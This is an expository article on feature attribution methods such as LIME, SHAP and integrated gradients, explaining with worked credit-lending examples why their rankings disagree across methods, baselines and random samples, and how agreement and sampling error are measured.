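# Disagreement and instability of feature attributions across methods, random seeds and samples

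## Feature attributions and how their agreement is measured

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each input feature contributed to a machine learning model's output on one input. A feature can be a column in a table, a word in a text or a pixel in an image. Software usually displays the scores as a ranked list or as a coloured highlight over the input. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these scores to justify decisions to the people affected, guide human reviewers and show regulators that they follow the rules.

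*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from lending, in which a credit model rejects an applicant, Alice. The three features with the largest scores are her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, so she might try again with a smaller or shorter loan. When the same software runs again on the same model and application, the top three are her savings status, checking account status and credit history. The two lists have no features in common, even though the prediction is unchanged.

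Whether Alice should act on either list depends on whether it estimates a definite quantity, and how closely. For an attribution, that is the target quantity, the exact number the method would return with unlimited computation. Some methods compute it exactly, and others approximate it by random sampling. Faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the model computes, is a separate matter, because a list can be identical on every run and still be unfaithful.

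### Six common methods

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs only the model's outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, often thousands, by deleting random words or greying out random patches of an image. It runs the model on every copy and fits a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares. A copy at distance D from the original gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where the user sets the width σ, so closer copies count for more. To limit the number of features in the explanation, LIME first picks K of them with the Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the linear model using only those K, whose coefficients are the attribution.

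SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value splits a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, let the features be the players. A coalition S is a subset of features that SHAP treats as present while it treats the others as absent. The value function v(S) is the rule that gives the model's output when only that coalition is present. If N is the set of all d features, feature i receives

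$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature i joins coalition S. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the fraction in front of it is a probability. If the features are added one at a time in random order, the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S are added before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when i is added.

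A hypothetical model predicts the probability of default from two features, savings and loan amount. Its output is 0.30 with neither feature present, 0.40 with savings alone, 0.50 with loan amount alone and 0.88 with both. Savings raises the output by 0.10 if it is added first and by 0.38 if it is added second, an average of 0.24. Loan amount raises it by 0.20 or 0.48, an average of 0.34. These averages are the features' attribution scores, and they sum to 0.58, the full difference between 0.30 and 0.88.

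Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the value function must substitute values for the features outside the coalition. SHAP usually takes them from a background sample, a set of rows from the training data. According to Hwang and colleagues, 100 rows is a common size in SHAP's own tutorials. For a coalition S, the method keeps the applicant's own values for the features in S, copies the remaining values from each background row, and averages the model's outputs to get v(S). The background sample serves as SHAP's baseline, the reference against which a method measures a feature's contribution. An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d coalitions, which is over a million at 20 features. KernelSHAP, the version for arbitrary models, uses a random selection of coalitions and a weighted regression much like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights so that a regression over all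 the coalitions would return the exact Shapley values.

The other four methods use derivatives, so they need a differentiable model, such as a neural network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the plain gradient in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by differentiating the predicted class's score with respect to every pixel, then rank the pixels by the size of the derivative. Near the given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear function with these derivatives as its coefficients, so a large derivative marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the class score a lot.

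Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show how this differs from the gradient alone with a linear model of future capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, whatever the sums invested. If someone puts 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 500, which reverses the order. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a feature with the value zero always scores zero under this method, so if 0 stands for black, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted.

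Integrated gradients deals with a different failure. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a function of one input that climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although the input has plainly raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′, for instance an all-black image, and average the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

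$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(z(t)\bigr)\,dt, \qquad z(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here z(t) is the point a fraction t of the way along the line, and ∂ᵢf is the derivative with respect to feature i. In the example, with the baseline at 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the average slope is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Exact SHAP scores also have this property, with the average output on the background sample in place of f(x′), but the plain gradient does not.

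SmoothGrad starts from the observation that a network's derivatives can jump about between images that no person could tell apart. Smilkov and colleagues add random Gaussian noise to the input, compute the gradient there, repeat this n times and take the mean:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They favour noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and around 50 noisy copies.

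### Four sources of variation

LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad draw random numbers. The plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients do not, so they return the same scores every time for a given model and input, apart from rounding. Their scores can still change for other reasons, and it helps to distinguish four situations.

| Source | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
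| Method disagreement | model and input | the attribution method |
| Sampling variation | model, input, method and its settings | the random draws inside the method |
| Training variation | task, input and method | the model, after training with another seed, data sample or settings |
| Input sensitivity | model and method | the input, slightly, while the prediction hardly moves |

Alice's two lists differ because of sampling variation. It is the only one of the four sources that more computation can reduce, because more draws bring the scores closer to a fixed target quantity. Fixing the random seed makes the list repeatable but doesn't reduce its error, since the list is still one arbitrary draw.

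Under training variation, both lists can be right, each about its own model. The two models may be equally accurate and may both refuse Alice, yet compute their answers differently. The disagreement is not a problem if the bank wants to know about the model it has deployed, but it is a problem if somebody reads the list as a fact about lending or about Alice.

Attributions that change between two neighbouring inputs can also be faithful, since the model may really behave differently on them. Lipschitz stability, one formal requirement in the survey by Sarpong and Commey, requires a constant L such that the attributions of any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Disagreement between methods often means only that they estimate different quantities.

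In practice, an analyst who retrains a model and then reruns KernelSHAP sees training variation and sampling variation combined. To separate them, Hwang and colleagues use one seed for training the model and another for drawing the background rows, and change one while holding the other fixed.

The effect of changing the background sample is harder to classify. If the analyst uses the 100 rows to approximate the whole training set, the target quantity is the Shapley value with the whole training set as background, and differences between draws are sampling variation. But if the analyst uses the 100 rows to define what an absent feature means, drawing new rows changes the target quantity. Hwang and colleagues treat randomly drawn rows as an approximation and backgrounds compressed by a clustering algorithm as a definition. That seems right, because an analyst who draws rows at random has no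 reason to prefer those particular rows.

### Measures of agreement

Scores from different methods have no common unit. LIME returns regression coefficients and SHAP returns shares of an output, so a score of 0.2 may not mean the same thing in both. Most measures of agreement therefore compare rankings or signs. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines six such measures, drawn from interviews with data scientists. Four apply to the top-k set, the k features with the largest absolute scores.

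The two invented attributions below show how the measures behave. Both explain the same refusal. Positive scores push towards refusal, and each column adds up to 0.58.

| Feature | First attribution | Rank | Second attribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 | 2 |
| Loan duration | 0.19 | 2 | 0.18 | 3 |
| Savings | 0.18 | 3 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Credit history | 0.02 | 4 | −0.01 | 5 |
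| Existing credit lines | −0.01 | 5 | 0.02 | 4 |

Each top-k measure counts the features that meet a condition and divides by k.

| Measure | Condition | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | in both top-k sets | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | in both sets, at the same rank | 0 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | in both sets, with the same sign | 1 | 0.6 |
| Signed rank agreement | in both sets, with the same rank and sign | 0 | 0 |

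At k = 3, the two sets contain the same features, but no feature has the same rank in both. Savings has moved from third place to first, pushing loan amount and loan duration down one place each. Rank agreement counts only exact matches in rank, so a single move near the top can reduce it to zero. Krishna and colleagues also try a softer version, weighted rank agreement, in which each shared feature scores 1 minus its difference in rank divided by k. Here loan amount and loan duration score 2/3 each and savings scores 1/3, and dividing the sum by k gives 0.56.

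Feature agreement is lenient in its own way. It must reach 1 when k equals the number of features, and it is high by luck alone when k comes close. Two random orderings of d features share on average a fraction k/d of their top-k sets: 60% for the top three of five features, 15% for the top three of twenty. A feature agreement of 0.6 is thus worthless on the first dataset and quite strong on the second. (For rank agreement the corresponding figure is 1/d, or 20% with five features.)

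The remaining two of the six measures compare the order of a set of features that the user chooses, such as salary and credit score, or simply all of them. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference in rank δ of each feature:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In the example, the squared differences are 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both attributions put in the same order. Five features make ten pairs, and three of them flip (savings with loan amount, savings with loan duration, and credit history with existing credit lines), so the agreement is 0.7. Kendall's τ is the number of matching pairs minus the number of flipped pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable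 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses it for rankings in individual explanations. Without ties, τ and pairwise rank agreement carry the same information on different scales.

Work on repeated runs also uses the top-k Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of features in both top-k sets divided by the number in either. It is feature agreement on a different, reversed scale, where 0 means identical sets and 1 means sets with no features in common. For k = 3 it can take only four values: 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A distance of 0.5 means that one of the three features has changed, not half the list. In the example, the distance is 0 at k = 3 because the top three features are the same, and 1 at k = 1 because the leading feature differs.

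Rank-biased overlap avoids the choice of a single k. Webber and colleagues devised it for comparing search results, where, as *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) explains, the top ranks matter more and should carry more weight. Let A_ℓ be the share of the first ℓ features that two lists have in common. In the example A₁ to A₅ are 0, 0.5, 1, 0.75 and 1. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of these numbers, with weights that shrink by a factor p at every step down the list. Hwang and colleagues use the form

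$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d A_d$$

with p = 1 − 1/d, which is 0.8 for five features. The example gives 0.69. That number needs some care, because two complete lists of the same five features must overlap lower down, and even an exactly reversed list scores 0.53 at this setting. On the scale that is really available, 0.69 is nearer to the bottom than to the top.

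Ties complicate every measure that uses ranks. They are common in LIME, where all features outside the chosen K get a score of zero, and software may then order those features arbitrarily, for example by their position in the table. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) develop three ways of handling ties and show that they can give quite different values from the original rank-biased overlap, which ignores ties.

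Scores from a single method share a unit, so two attributions can also be compared by the distance between their score vectors, usually the ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences). For the two attributions above, this distance is 0.049, about 15% of the length of the first vector, but all five ranks differ. Ranks depend on the gaps between neighbouring scores, which the distance ignores. In the first attribution, loan amount leads loan duration by 0.01, so lowering the first score and raising the second by slightly more than 0.005 each swaps their ranks, at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.007. Conversely, raising the score of loan amount from 0.20 to 0.30 and leaving the others unchanged gives a distance of 0.10, about twice that between the two attributions, but every feature keeps its rank.

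The gaps also explain why feature agreement is perfect at k = 3. In the first attribution, the third- and fourth-ranked features differ by 0.16, far more than the small shifts that reorder the top three. Alice can't tell a gap of 0.16 from one of 0.01 if she sees only the ranking.

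## Mathematical analysis of why methods differ without any error

Two methods can both compute their target quantities exactly and still rank the features of one prediction in opposite orders. An example is the function f(a, b) = a² + 7b at the input a = 3, b = 1, where the output is 16.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Leader | What the score of a measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | 7 | b | slope in a at a = 3 |
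| Gradient times input | 18 | 7 | a | that slope times 3 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 9 | 7 | a | change in output as a goes from 0 to 3 |
| Shapley values, baseline (2, 0) | 5 | 7 | b | change in output as a goes from 2 to 3 |

The first two rows follow from the derivatives of f, which are 2a and 7. The other two use the fact that f is the sum of one term in a and one term in b, which means the order in which features join a coalition doesn't matter. The Shapley value of a is therefore 3² minus the square of its baseline value. Integrated gradients gives the same number because it multiplies the average of the slope 2a between the baseline and 3 by the distance between them.

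Anyone can check these scores by evaluating f. Raising a from 3 to 3.01 raises the output by 0.0601, about six times the step, and lowering a from 3 to 0 lowers the output by 9. The score of 18 is the exact product of the slope and the value of a, but the output would fall by 18 only if the slope stayed at 6 all the way down to a = 0. The slope changes along the way, so 18 is twice the actual drop.

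Part of the disagreement comes from units. The gradient measures output per unit of a feature, while integrated gradients measures an amount of output. Dividing the integrated gradients scores (9, 7) by the distances from the baseline, 3 and 1, gives average slopes of 3 and 7, which rank b first, as the gradient does. The gradient's ranking also depends on the units used to record a. If those units are a tenth the size, the value of a becomes 30 instead of 3 and its gradient drops from 6 to 0.6, while gradient times input stays at 18.

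Changing units cannot reconcile the attributions from the two baselines, because the baselines make different comparisons. If a counts missed payments and f is a risk score, the baseline (0, 0) compares the applicant with someone who has missed none, and the baseline (2, 0) compares them with someone who has missed two. A background sample with half its rows at each baseline gives attributions of (7, 7), so the two features tie.

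Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also differ when they use the same baseline, if the features interact. For example, the function a²b rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). If the features change one at a time, the second to change gets credit for the whole rise, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Shapley values average over the two orders, so each feature gets ½. Integrated gradients moves both features together along the diagonal. At the point (t, t), the derivatives with respect to a and b are 2t² and t², which average to ⅔ and ⅓ as t goes from 0 to 1. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the total depends only on the two endpoints, but each feature's share depends on the path between them.

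### Methods as approximations in different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a more general account of such differences. They show that eight common methods, including all six described earlier, fit a simple model g to the complex model f around the input x₀:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

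Here ξ is a random disturbance of the input, the distribution 𝒵 defines the neighbourhood, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f there. In all eight methods, g is linear and its coefficients are the attribution. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

| Method | How it disturbs the input | What g must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | adds Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | derivatives of f |
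| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise of fixed width | derivatives of f |
| Gradient times input | multiplies the input by a number just below 1 | derivatives of f |
| Integrated gradients | multiplies the input by a random number from 0 to 1 | derivatives of f |
| LIME | sets random features to zero, with LIME's weights | outputs of f |
| KernelSHAP | sets random features to zero, with the Shapley weights | outputs of f |

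(The remaining two are occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero, and C-LIME, a version of LIME with Gaussian noise.)

The table reproduces the scores for a² + 7b. When g is fitted to derivatives under squared error, the best coefficients are the average derivatives over the neighbourhood. Gaussian noise around a = 3 leaves the average of 2a at 6, so SmoothGrad agrees with the gradient here. For methods that rescale the input by a factor t, the derivative is with respect to t. The derivative for a is 18t, which averages 9 for t between 0 and 1 and approaches 18 for t near 1. For KernelSHAP and LIME, switching a and b on and off gives the outputs 0, 9, 7 and 16. A linear model with coefficients 9 and 7 fits all four outputs exactly, so the weights make no difference.

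Which line fits better depends on the value of a. With b held at 1, the gradient corresponds to the tangent line 16 + 6(a − 3), and integrated gradients from (0, 0) corresponds to the line 7 + 3a, which matches the true outputs at a = 0 and a = 3. At a = 3.1, the tangent is off by 0.01 and the other line by 0.31. At a = 0, the tangent is off by 9 and the other line is exact.

Han and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error any linear model can have against f over all inputs. Then for every explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. To prove this, they take the input where the explanation's error is largest and use the straight line from x₀ to that input as the new neighbourhood. The error at that input is at least d because no linear model has a smaller worst-case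 error.

The result is modest because it follows from the fact that a straight line can't match a curve everywhere. The neighbourhood where the approximation is poor may also extend far from the input, and for a linear f the distance d is zero, which makes the theorem trivial. In practice, the theorem means that nobody can say which method is best without first specifying a neighbourhood.

Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features and explained 100 of its predictions. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar attributions. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input also resembled one another, although some run regressions and others take derivatives. The methods grouped by how they perturb the input, which they would have no reason to do if programming errors or noise caused most of the disagreement.

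They also ranked the methods by a common test of faithfulness, which changes the features with the lowest scores and checks that the prediction hardly changes. Methods that scale features or set them to zero did best when the test replaced those features with zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added Gaussian noise. So the way the test changes the features largely determines which method ranks highest.

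For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the coefficients of a linear model. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this, while the other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. This is a sensible check, but it favours methods that answer one particular question. In the earlier example of two investments, someone deciding where to put the next euro needs the coefficients, 1.05 and 10, while someone asking where the capital came from needs the products, 1,050 and 500.

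### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Two programs can both compute exact Shapley values, on the same model and data, and still disagree about a feature that the model never uses. The cause is the value function. Let X be a random row of the data, x the input, and S̄ the features outside coalition S. The marginal and the conditional value functions are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

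The marginal version is the earlier procedure, which uses background rows that need not resemble the input. The conditional version averages the output only over rows that share the input's values for the features in S. The two agree if the features are independent.

Suppose a model returns a risk of 1 for anyone who has missed a payment and 0 for everyone else, regardless of overdrafts. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, half have an overdraft, and 90% of those with an overdraft have missed a payment. Suppose one particular applicant has both.

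| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither feature) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(missed payment) | 1 | 1 |
| v(overdraft) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of missed payment | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value of overdraft | 0 | 0.2 |

The conditional and marginal versions differ only in v(overdraft). Learning that somebody has an overdraft raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, so the conditional version gives the overdraft some credit. The marginal version gives it none, because changing the overdraft never changes the output.

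Researchers once treated marginal Shapley values as an easier-to-compute approximation of conditional ones, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). Later work defended marginal values in their own right because they always give zero to a feature the model does not use. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates this advantage with body mass index and weight, which are strongly correlated. Marginal values show which of the two a model uses, which helps with debugging, whereas conditional values tend to spread the credit over both.

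A drawback of the marginal version is that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. To find v(overdraft) above, it pairs an overdraft with a clean payment record half of the time, though only 5% of applicants have that combination. This is harmless for such a simple rule, but a flexible model may return almost anything on inputs unlike its training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the inputs for a case with two correlated features, and some lie well outside the model's training data. The conditional version avoids this problem but requires estimating the conditional averages, which is much harder.

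Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice of value function depends on the application. They find that one performs better for credit risk modelling and the other for biological discovery. This is more convincing than a general verdict for either. An attribution of 0.2 to the overdraft would mislead an applicant who wants a different decision, because closing her overdraft wouldn't change it. An attribution of zero would mislead an auditor who asks whether people with overdrafts fare worse under the model, since 90% of them get the high risk score.

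The name "SHAP" is used for both conditional and marginal versions of the method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but computed marginal ones in their experiments. TreeSHAP, the version for models built from decision trees, has an option for each. Correlated features also make attributions vary between retrained models, and a later section gives a theorem about this.

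### What complete and linear methods cannot tell a user

For a broad class of models, SHAP and integrated gradients cannot be relied on to show whether raising a feature would raise the output, even when the user knows the method, the baseline and the value function. Bilodeau and colleagues published a proof of this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

It concerns methods that satisfy both completeness, discussed earlier with integrated gradients, and linearity. A method is linear in the paper's narrow sense if, for a sum of one-feature functions, it gives each feature the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP have both properties.

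The theorem also assumes that the feature can move by some distance δ in both directions and that the baseline puts some weight outside that interval. A single training row outside the interval can be enough. The model class must also include models that behave in any chosen way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this requirement.

Now let a user choose two candidate behaviours for the model inside the interval, such as rising and falling, and any rule that turns an attribution into a verdict between them. Specificity is the rule's chance of accepting "rising" when it is true, and sensitivity is its chance of rejecting "rising" when "falling" is true, each for the model on which the rule does worst. For every complete and linear method and every such rule,

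$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss has 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee anything better.

Replacing a² in the function a² + 7b with another function, h(a), shows how the proof works. The function h rises linearly from 0 at a = 0 to 15 at a = 2, then falls by 6 per unit, so that h(3) = 9. From baseline (0, 0), both a² + 7b and h(a) + 7b get the scores (9, 7) at the input (3, 1). But near that input, increasing a raises the first function's output and lowers the second's. The general proof does the same for any score and any pair of behaviours. It keeps the chosen behaviour inside the interval and adjusts the function's slope outside it until the difference from the baseline average equals the required score.

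Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two tasks. In recourse, a person asks whether to increase or decrease a feature. In the search for spurious features, an analyst asks, for instance, whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. A positive score does not imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to it.

The theorem compares two models under one method, rather than two methods on one model, but later summaries misstate it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a short list of intuitive properties at once, and infer that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. In the theorem's counterexamples, however, every complete and linear method returns the same score. SHAP and integrated gradients can therefore agree perfectly even when their shared score does not indicate the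 direction of the effect, so their agreement is not evidence that either method indicates it correctly.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, but scores can also disagree with the slope in ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues look at the one-feature models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For certain baselines, the score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope in more than a quarter of these models.

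They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and tried to predict that change from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, though not reliably, and no method clearly beat guessing on images. The SHAP scores contained some sampling error, but integrated gradients draws no random samples and did about as badly, so sampling is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor results.

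Some model behaviour can still be inferred reliably. If the model is linear, SHAP and integrated gradients identify its behaviour correctly. For small enough changes, the gradient distinguishes a sensitive feature from an insensitive one without error, whatever the model does far away. Running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can also detect sensitivity. In one example with ten features and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never produce false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem for conditional Shapley values but leave it to future work.

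*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that if the model could be any polynomial, its value and gradient at one input are compatible with any labels at any finite number of other inputs. If the model's gradients are bounded and change smoothly, the gradient at one input limits how the model can behave elsewhere. How much a user can infer from an attribution therefore depends on what she already knows about the model.

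### When two attributions are comparable

Sarpong and Commey (July 2026) propose that a disagreement between two methods on one prediction is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a perturbation distribution (the random disturbances that the method applies). Otherwise, they argue, the disagreement reflects those choices rather than the model.

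In their procedure for investigating a disagreement, the analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output, since a probability and its raw score can have different attributions, and that both use the same features, such as words rather than word fragments. She then compares value functions and baselines, and measures each method's approximation error against a run that uses more computation. She should report a substantive disagreement only if all of this matches.

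The procedure is useful, but the rule is too strong. Two exact methods that share all these choices usually compute the same quantity, so any difference between them is usually numerical error or a bug, not information about the model. Differences between methods that do not share these choices can be informative to an analyst who knows what each method computes. For a linear model, integrated gradients, Shapley values and the gradient times the distance from the baseline all coincide. The gap between 18 and 9 for a² + 7b therefore proves that the function curves between the baseline and the input. The gap between ⅔ and ½ for a²b proves that the features interact, since the two methods agree on any sum of one-feature functions. The gap between 0.2 and 0 for the overdraft comes from a correlation in the data.

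Probably a good deal of the disagreement that researchers report arises because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey observe that the most common comparisons are between quantities such as the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, and it would be strange if these agreed. The grouping of methods that Han and colleagues found also supports this explanation. The low rates of agreement in published comparisons, which a later section reports, are therefore weak evidence that any particular method is faulty.

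The mismatch cannot explain every disagreement. Alice's two lists differ even though they came from one method with one set of choices. Some methods also fail outright. Guided backpropagation, which alters the usual calculation of derivatives in a neural network, produces image highlights that look much the same after someone replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. If its highlights disagree with those of integrated gradients, a difference in what the two methods measure about the trained model is not an adequate explanation.

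Knowing about the mismatch does not solve the applicant's problem either. Alice wants to know what to change, but a ranked list of features comes with no statement of the question it answers. Even if the bank gave her exact Shapley values and documented every choice behind them, and loan amount ranked first, a slightly smaller loan might still make a refusal more likely. It would be more useful to her if the bank ran the model again on the application she is considering.

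## Mathematical analysis of sampling error in SHAP and LIME

The Shapley values that Alice's bank gives her would usually be estimates, because an exact calculation needs all 2^d coalitions of the d features. Every coalition has a nonzero weight in the formula for each feature, so a program can't safely skip any without some knowledge of the model. German Credit, the dataset behind Alice's example, has 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions. Averaging each coalition over 100 background rows takes about 6.5 million model runs for one applicant, and every further feature doubles that. SHAP's documentation gives a default budget of 2d + 2,048 evaluations, which is 2,080 here, or about 3% of the coalitions.

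### The standard error of a Shapley value

The simplest estimate uses the fact that a Shapley value is an average over random orders. A program draws an order, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. It repeats this for n orders and averages each feature's changes. If a single change has standard deviation σ, the sum of n independent changes has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, so

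$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the earlier two-feature model, the two possible changes for savings are 0.10 and 0.38, so σ is 0.14 and the standard error after 100 random orders is 0.014. Halving the standard error takes 400 orders in total.

Errors of this size matter most when two scores are close. Suppose two features have true values of 0.10 and 0.08, both have σ = 0.2, and their errors are independent. At n = 100, each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The difference between them averages 0.02, with a standard error of √(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028. By the central limit theorem the difference is roughly normal, and the order comes out wrong whenever it falls below zero, which is 0.71 standard errors below its mean. For a true gap Δ, the probability is

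$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two runs contradict each other when exactly one of them has the order wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Orders n | Standard error of each score | Wrong order | Two runs contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 24% | 36% |
| 400 | 0.010 | 8% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.3% | 2.5% |

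Agreement between two runs is only mildly reassuring. At n = 100, both runs are right 58% of the time and both are wrong 6% of the time, so when they agree, there is still a 9% chance that the order is wrong.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of orders needed for a chosen risk of misranking the two features. For a 1% risk, n is about 1,100 when the gap is 0.02, about 4,300 when it is 0.01 and about 430,000 when it is 0.001. If the two true values are equal, two runs rank the features differently half the time at any n.

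Assuming independent errors can slightly understate the error in the difference between two features, because the changes within one order always add up to the same total. When one feature gets more, the others together get less. In the two-feature model, the errors of savings and loan amount are exact opposites, and the difference between one pair of changes has a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.20 if the errors were independent. With many features the typical pair is nearly independent, but two features that interact strongly may swap places more often than the table shows.

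### KernelSHAP as a regression

KernelSHAP uses every sampled coalition for all features at once by fitting a regression. Let z be a list of zeros and ones that records which features are present. The regression approximates v(z) by v(∅) + Σ zᵢβᵢ, with the constraint that the coefficients βᵢ add up to v(N) − v(∅). A coalition of s features gets the weight

$$\mu(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

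Instead of using all coalitions, KernelSHAP draws n of them with probabilities proportional to these weights and fits an ordinary regression to them.

Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, worked out how good the result is. The solution depends on two averages. One is the matrix A = E[zzᵀ], which records how often each pair of features is present together. The other is the vector b = E[z(v(z) − v(∅))], which links the presence of each feature to the output. The original KernelSHAP estimates both from the same sample. But A doesn't depend on the model, so a program can calculate it exactly and estimate only b. Covert and Lee call this version unbiased KernelSHAP. Its estimate β̄ₙ depends linearly on a sample average, so on average it equals the vector of Shapley values φ, and the central limit theorem applies:

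$$\sqrt{n}\,(\bar\beta_n - \phi) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The covariance matrix Σ is easy to estimate from the same draws.

One might expect the version with the exact A to be more accurate, but it is much less so. With savings and loan amount there are only two coalitions to draw, savings alone and loan amount alone, each with probability ½. The true scores are 0.24 and 0.34. Ten draws can give these estimates:

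| Savings alone / loan amount alone | Original (savings, loan amount) | Unbiased (savings, loan amount) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 0.24, 0.34 | 0.24, 0.34 |
| 6 / 4 | 0.21, 0.37 | 0.33, 0.25 |
| 4 / 6 | 0.27, 0.31 | 0.15, 0.43 |

Ten draws split unevenly about 75% of the time. In the 6/4 sample, savings is present more often than the exact A implies, and the unbiased version attributes the extra output to savings, which reverses the ranking. The original version matches the outputs to the coalitions in the sample, so most of this error cancels. If v is a sum of feature effects, the error cancels completely once the sample contains enough different coalitions.

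Covert and Lee measured the trade-off by explaining one prediction from a census income model 250 times. They split the mean squared error into variance, the scatter of the estimates around their own average, and squared bias, the squared distance from that average to the true values. Variance made up nearly all of the error for both versions. They recommend the original because it had almost no bias and far less variance.

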